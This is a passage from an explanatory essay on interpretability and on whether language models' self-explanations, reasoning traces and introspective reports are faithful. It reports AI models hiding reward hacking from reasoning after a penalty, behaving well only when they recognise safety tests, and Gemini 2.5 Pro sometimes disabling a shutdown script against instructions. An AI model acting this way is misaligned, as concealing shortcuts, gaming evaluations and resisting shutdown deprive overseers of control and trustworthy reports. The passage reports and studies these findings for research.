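The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A teacher who asks it may want to know how the pupil worked out the answer, or may want an argument that the answer is right. Claude's reply is a correct argument that 36 and 59 make 95, but a false account of how Claude calculated the sum.

Explanations also differ in level. Some give reasons, such as that 6 and 9 make 15 or that a patient's symptoms suggest a certain disease. Others describe the mechanism, which Millière and Buckner, following the philosophy of science, call an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce the behaviour. A chatbot can give its reasons faithfully without listing its attention heads, just as a doctor can explain a diagnosis without listing neurons. The explanation is unfaithful if no internal state with the stated content helped to cause the answer.

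The Anthropic researchers found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its answer matched its internal computation. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, explaining that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but features representing it were active before Claude answered. When they suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

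So Claude cited a factor that had helped cause its suggestion. This is a single case, and a medical textbook would give the same reason, so the match doesn't prove that Claude produced the explanation by consulting its own state. It does show that an explanation in terms of reasons can be true of a network.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained the sum after answering, so the explanation could not have caused the answer. A reasoning model writes its steps first, so they can influence the answer. If Claude had written out the ones, the carry and the tens before answering, carrying might have been part of how it reached 95. But the written steps could also have no effect on the answer, or affect it in a way that a reader wouldn't guess.

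One way to test whether a model explains its answers faithfully is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In an invented example, a model picks option C on 10 of 100 questions, and on 60 of them once the prompt hints at C. The hint must have caused at least 50 of those answers. If only 20 of the explanations mention the hint, at least 30 are unfaithful because they omit a cause of the answer. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models made up explanations when biasing features of the prompt had caused their answers.

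A hint test detects a missing reason, but it can't tell whether the reasons that do appear are sound. That is hard to judge in ordinary language, where a vague step may have several readings. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small transformers from scratch to write reasoning that a program can check. The task was to find a route through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The reasoning was a record, or trace, of a standard search algorithm called A\*, which always explores next the square with the lowest value of

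f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A square four steps from the start, with the goal three columns and two rows away, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. Each training example gave the maze, then the trace, then the route. To check a new trace, the program replayed it and rejected it if any step was illegal, such as entering a wall, or if the trace led to a different route from the one the model gave.

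Valmeekam and colleagues also made a second version of the training data, in which each maze kept its own correct route but came with a trace from an unrelated maze. They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct routes. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the kind it had trained on. A route counts as correct if it legally reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

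| Mazes and training traces | Correct routes | Valid traces among these | Correct routes after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Loops allowed, matching traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Loops allowed, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

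The swapped traces helped at least as much as the matching ones. A model trained on mazes without loops, using routes but no traces, found 10% of the correct routes. Training on a mix of matching and swapped traces gave worse results than training on either kind alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. On mazes harder than any in training, a model trained on matching traces still found some correct routes, but only about half of those routes came with a valid trace.

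In the third row of the table, reinforcement learning made the routes much better and the traces much worse. *Position* (2025), from the same research group, explains that this kind of training makes any text that ended in a correct answer more likely, whether or not the steps in between were valid, so there is no reason to expect the traces to improve along with the routes.

These results undermine the assumption that a right answer implies sound reasoning. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because an invalid trace could accurately record a faulty procedure, and a valid one could have no influence on the route. The standard for validity is also strict, since one illegal step invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens. The models had only about 380 million weights and were not trained on English, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from training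 an existing 8-billion-weight model on the same task.

### Penalising what a model writes

If developers reward or punish a model's written reasoning, they may change what the model writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written thoughts. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

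Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

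In a similar run where the thoughts were hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

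Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning when asked to. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. When a model has more of this control, the fact that its reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut is weaker evidence that it didn't take one.

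### Reports that depend on internal states

Some of models' statements about themselves do depend on the internal states they describe. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it answered that it could find no record of him. They traced this answer to "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated these suppressing features for Batkin, Claude named a sport, apparently at random.

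Whether Claude admitted ignorance thus depended on an internal sign that the name was familiar. But Claude can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Features for a familiar name were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline to answer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report a state that a researcher has planted in them. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.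 This is the steering used with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, except that the model has to report the change.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written the concept can infer the injection by reading its own text. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", Claude denied detecting anything, wrote the word in a sentence where it made no sense, and then corrected itself.

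With the best choice of injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Some versions trained to avoid refusals often made such false reports, and base models made them about as often as they succeeded, or more often, so the ability seems to depend heavily on post-training.

Lindsey checked some simpler explanations for the detections. The vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. To check whether the model claimed a detection just so it could write the word, Lindsey told it to write about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. But many of the details that Claude added, such as how a thought felt, may be invented, and Lindsey doesn't count them as evidence. Lindsey also doesn't claim to have found the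 internal state that represents having a thought, as opposed to the thought itself.

Another experiment tested whether a model can tell which words are its own. Lindsey inserted "bread" as Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude then said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from just before the reply, Claude said the word was intentional. This second report was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word, but the change shows that Claude's report depended on its earlier activations, as a report of an intention should.

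### Replications and a simpler explanation

Other researchers have since detected the effect in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a replication by Vogel in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. *Latent Introspection* found that injections in such models can change the scores for the next token even when the sampled answer is that nothing happened. In a hypothetical case where an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to 10%, nine out of ten answers would still be "no".

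Training can make models much better at detecting steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Rivera and Africa, who briefly trained models to do this. Their best model detected 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms, and identified 71.2% of concepts that it had not met in this training. Unlike ordinary training, this training gave the models a signal that depended on whether their reports matched their activations.

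It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald replicated the effect in open models and investigated a mechanism they call probability matching. Steering changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, so the actual text may become improbable, and the model may be reacting to that mismatch. *Latent Introspection* reports a related criticism, that models which pass the detection test cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input.

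If this is right, the models detect that something is out of place and describe it as an injected thought because the prompt has suggested that description. Their reports would still depend on an internal state, but would be more specific than what the models can detect. Detecting a general anomaly can't easily explain how Opus 4.1 names the right concept, though the injected vector makes related words more likely whether or not the model detects anything.

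### When an output is evidence about the mechanism

A model's description of its own workings is evidence about them if the description would probably have been different had the workings been different. The description's content can't establish this, so researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the description changes with it, or compare many descriptions with internal states they already know.

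Lindsey's figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly such a report indicates an injection. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3%. Suppose the probability of an injection is 50% beforehand. If Opus 4.1 reports one and names the concept, the probability rises to at least 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03), or 87%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44%, counting every unsuccessful trial as a denial. A report is therefore much stronger evidence than a denial, which tells us very little. These numbers hold only for this model, prompt and kind of injection, and the same report from a version of the model that often raises false alarms would be much weaker evidence.

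Claude's explanation of the sum fails this test, since it would probably have described carrying no matter how it had added. Its mistakes could be more informative than its explanation. A pupil who forgets to carry the one gets 85. A network that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the total could answer 85 if its estimate is too low, or 105 if it is too high. A tester could give a model thousands of sums hard enough for it to get some wrong, then count how many answers are too low and how many are too high, without asking it how it adds.

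## Which question researchers think should come first

Researchers disagree about which question about language models should come first, and some doubt that the others' work is worth doing. To find out how a model adds, for example, one researcher might count its mistakes on thousands of sums, and another might trace its circuits. A third might want to decide what a system must do to qualify as adding before anyone runs an experiment.

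### Two surveys

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies and builds language technology. The survey ran half a year before the release of ChatGPT. The results cover the 327 respondents, out of 480, who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main publications. They make up about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

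Of the respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense." For models that also learn from images or other data, 67% agreed. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language. So at least about 15% thought a model could learn to understand language from text alone but did not agree that text-only tests could measure its understanding.

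Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should. Two people could therefore have agreed about everything a model does and still given opposite answers. The even split also depends on who took part. In the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main society. If they had made up 35% of the respondents and each group's answers had stayed the same, about 46% of all respondents would have agreed.

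For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. The respondents' most popular criteria for intelligence were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and for each of these, between 54% and 59% thought that current systems lacked it. The 16.2% who counted building intelligent systems among their research goals were more likely to call current systems intelligent. This may be because optimists choose that goal or because having it makes people optimistic.

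The two surveys can't show a trend because they had different respondents and different questions, one about what some future model could do and the other about current systems. Both predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, which may have changed some people's minds about reasoning.

### The two camps of 2022

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described the field as split into two factions. One believed the models truly understood language, citing their fluent conversation and high scores on comprehension tests. The other replied that the models had no experience of the world and so could connect a word like "tickle" only to other words, whereas people know what a tickle is because they have bodies.

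The sceptics also had a reason to distrust the scores. In one test, BERT read a short argument that felons should be allowed to vote, which mentioned someone who had stolen a car at 17. It then had to choose which statement fitted the argument better, that car theft is a felony or that it isn't. BERT did almost as well as people on such items. But researchers found that words like "not" helped give away the right answer, and when they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than chance.

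Mitchell and Krakauer ended with questions that the two camps had conflated. Is it a category mistake to speak of understanding in such systems? Do the models form anything like the concepts and causal mental models that people use? If they don't, could an enormous store of correlations still give them abilities equivalent to human understanding, or even a new kind of understanding? The first question depends on what "understanding" means, the second is about mechanism, and the third is mostly about ability. BERT's failure was evidence about its ability and, indirectly, its mechanism, but not about whether a system without a body could understand anything.

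### Bender against Bubeck

The same questions were still mixed together in March 2025, when Emily Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the study that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and had since moved to OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), they were asked whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data.

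Bender said that language models don't understand, because developers train them only on the form of words. In her view, a chatbot seems to make sense because its users supply the meaning. She called the claim that models do understand extraordinary and said it needed extraordinary evidence, including access to the training data. Without that access, nobody can tell whether a good answer shows reasoning or a close match to something in the data.

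Bubeck said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He described how quickly the models had advanced, from high-school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone. But he didn't think benchmarks could show understanding. He said people could judge it only by interacting with a system and probing it. He suggested that users ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something, instead of whether it understood anything itself.

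Neither answer refutes the other. Bender could accept all of Bubeck's examples of helpful chatbots, since a textbook also helps people understand things without understanding anything itself. Bubeck could accept her account of the training and still point to what the models can do. In closing, Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in schools, health care and the courts, while Bubeck urged them to try the tools and see whether they were valuable. Whether to use the models is largely separate from whether they understand, because a system could be safe and useful in a hospital without understanding anything, or dangerous there despite understanding a great deal.

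### Explaining the whole network

Researchers who start with mechanism disagree about how much of it they need to explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations within the field, including an "ambitious" one, whose goal is complete mechanistic understanding, and a "pragmatic" one, whose goal is specific improvements in safety.

The argument for trying to reverse-engineer models completely is that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. A model could learn to behave well only when it detects a test, and it would then pass every behavioural test it detected. If researchers could reverse-engineer that model completely, they would find whatever made it behave differently elsewhere. Researchers have reverse-engineered the small network that adds on a circle, but nobody has come close to doing the same with a large model.

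Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that nobody should expect to explain a large model from its smallest parts. They see little reason to think that anyone could compress a model's weights, which can take up a terabyte, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Other sciences of complex systems, such as meteorology, don't start from the smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many activations that correlate with a property such as honesty and testing whether changing those patterns changes the model's behaviour.

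In effect, they reject the explanatory optimism that Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field relies on. Their argument is persuasive about whole models, but it doesn't show that particular abilities lack short explanations. A description of the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 fits into a paragraph, and it correctly predicted what would happen when researchers swapped one feature for another. Top-down methods are also limited, because a pattern that appears with honesty on familiar examples may reflect something else that usually occurs with honesty, as happened with the probes for truth that failed on negated sentences.

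### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up the ambitious aim it had pursued. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new approach, and the team's leader explained the reasons for the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

Both use the same example. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" with those on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference from the activations during the safety tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda says the field's earlier pursuit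 of near-complete understanding was no use for this problem, but considers the simple subtraction important work.

The team itself spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with them. It made them better at reconstructing activations without learning whether this made them more useful. On concrete tasks, they were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors were better at detecting or changing a concept that the researcher already had in mind.

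The team now begins with a real goal and chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should show progress towards the goal. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. But proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly in a test and still miss every lie the model tells without writing that it intends to.

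One reader of the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so researchers who must justify their work in advance may miss the most important discoveries. The team conceded that this might be true, but replied that researchers already favour work driven by curiosity, and that the next person to join the field would probably do more good by being pragmatic.

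The subtraction in the Sonnet experiment changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test, so nobody can be sure that it will work on the next model. 8% is the rate to expect in real use only if the subtraction changed nothing else that affects behaviour. Checking that requires some of the mechanistic work that the team's pragmatic approach puts second.

### Experiments with prompts

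Sometimes the team investigates without looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence over the problems, the model always complied.

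Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that experiments like this are a behavioural science. They distinguish such experiments from prompt engineering, in which people look for wording that works without asking why. A scientific prompting study tests a claim that could turn out to be false, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's mathematics. They suggest that if we met an intelligent alien species, playing card games with it could teach us things we would struggle to learn by dissection.

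Such studies can separate explanations that a single test score can't. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount a series of experiments on false beliefs. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 didn't account for the change and seemed to have no grasp of beliefs. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the transparency implied. The models had made those errors because they didn't understand what a transparent bag implied, and they could represent the person's belief once they were given that fact.

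Critics complain that small changes in wording can drastically alter a model's answers. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is worth studying, because a comma that looks meaningless to a person may have predicted something in the training text. This is a good defence of the experiments, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a model has a stable ability.

They also claim that interpretability has mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had, but the DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders partly contradicts this. Later evidence counts more strongly against their claim that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", which they list as an advantage over human subjects. Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test, and its rate of misalignment was zero when measured by behaviour alone. Testers could try to disguise the test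 better, but they would need a way to check whether the model still recognised it.

### Methods from cognitive science

Psychologists have long had to study minds whose workings they could not observe directly, and Ku and colleagues propose using their methods on language models at all three of Marr's levels. At the computational level, for example, a researcher can check whether a model's judgements obey the rules of probability:

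P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0

If a model puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and the chance of no rain at 0.7, the two add up to 1.1, when they should add up to 1. GPT-4 made systematic errors of this kind, in a pattern much like the one psychologists find in people.

At the algorithmic level, researchers can ask a model how similar two things are, repeat this for many pairs, and draw a map on which similar things lie close together. For musical notes, the map is a helix for both people and language models, because they judge notes an octave apart to be especially similar. GPT-4's map of colours resembles the human colour wheel. Researchers can also look for associations that a model doesn't report. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor managers, but when it had to match words to the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office"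 and "salary" to Ben.

At the implementation level, activation patching is the counterpart of optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular brain cells. A model's similarity judgements about musical notes can suggest that it represents them on a helix. But people write about octaves, so a model could answer questions about notes as people do without using a helix to compute anything. Showing that the network uses the helix requires intervening on its activations.

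Ku and colleagues study models with methods designed for studying people. Using models to learn about people is more controversial, and the linguist Philip Resnik doubts that it works at any of Marr's levels. He compares models to aliens who have learned to produce language by reading everything ever written and whose brains we can probe, and he asks why we should expect to find the same mechanisms in them as in ourselves. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald agree that the comparison is apt, but they point to a growing body of work that finds parallels between the structures linguists posit and those that emerge in neural networks.

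### What a match with the brain shows

Some researchers look for such parallels in the brain. They record brain activity in people hearing or reading sentences, and run the same sentences through a language model. They then fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's activations, and test it on new sentences, where it often does well. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) suggests that the human language system "may have converged on a similar computational strategy".

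Elliot Murphy objected in 2026 that similarity between models and brains does not identify a mechanism. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) likewise says that a correlation shows two systems are functionally similar, but that they could still compute in different ways.

Mariya Toneva gives an example in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. It was puzzling that models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, while people listened to speech. When Toneva's group located and disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict this activity. Longer words generally take longer to say, so word length gives some information about the sound. The models could therefore predict the activity without processing speech as the auditory cortex does.

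Toneva's group could intervene on the model, but researchers have far fewer ways to intervene on a human brain. They also lack a standard for success. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes that researchers who compared networks with the visual system could check whether the layers matched a known hierarchy of brain regions. The anatomy of language is much less certain, so a high score for matching the brain is hard to interpret. Such a match can suggest where to look for a shared mechanism, but by itself it is weak evidence that there is one.

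### Looking inside for attitudes

None of the methods above determines whether Sonnet 4.5 literally "knew" it was in a test, as people naturally say, because none of them includes a criterion for when an internal state counts as knowledge or belief.

In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to connect the two inquiries, which he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a claim, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to rain. Chalmers argues that researchers should interpret a model's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of such attitudes, since they are central to how we explain people. The main challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to keep a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system. An entry might record the model's goal of answering the user and its belief, with 0.98 confidence, that Madrid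 is the capital of Spain.

A list of active features falls well short of this. Features for Madrid, Spain and capital cities could all be active when a model takes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to be true, when it takes it to be false, and when it is only reading a quiz question. A log must also record how the concepts combine and what attitude the model has to the result. Anyone building a log therefore has to make a philosophical decision about what counts as an attitude. If having a belief only means that ascribing it predicts behaviour well, as Dennett thought, much of the log could be built from behavioural tests. If it requires a particular kind of internal state, the log has to be built from the activations.

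In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams and colleagues argue that the field already depends on philosophical assumptions about its concepts and explanations, and that philosophers should help examine these throughout the research, not only afterwards. Philosophers also depend on interpretability research, since they can define belief precisely and still not know whether any model has beliefs.

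One example is the claim that Sonnet 4.5 believed it was in a test. Anthropic subtracted a direction from the model's activations and showed that this direction affects how the model behaves in tests. If the direction represents "this is a test", it should be able to do so wrongly, so a researcher could write a real request that looks like a test and see whether the activations and the behaviour both change. The researcher could then add a sentence denying that it is a test, and repeat everything with requests about medicine, code and law. This experiment requires carefully varied prompts, access to the activations and a decision beforehand about what counts as a belief. An engineer who only wants the safety tests to work again can subtract the direction without running the experiment, at least until a new model recognises tests in some other way.
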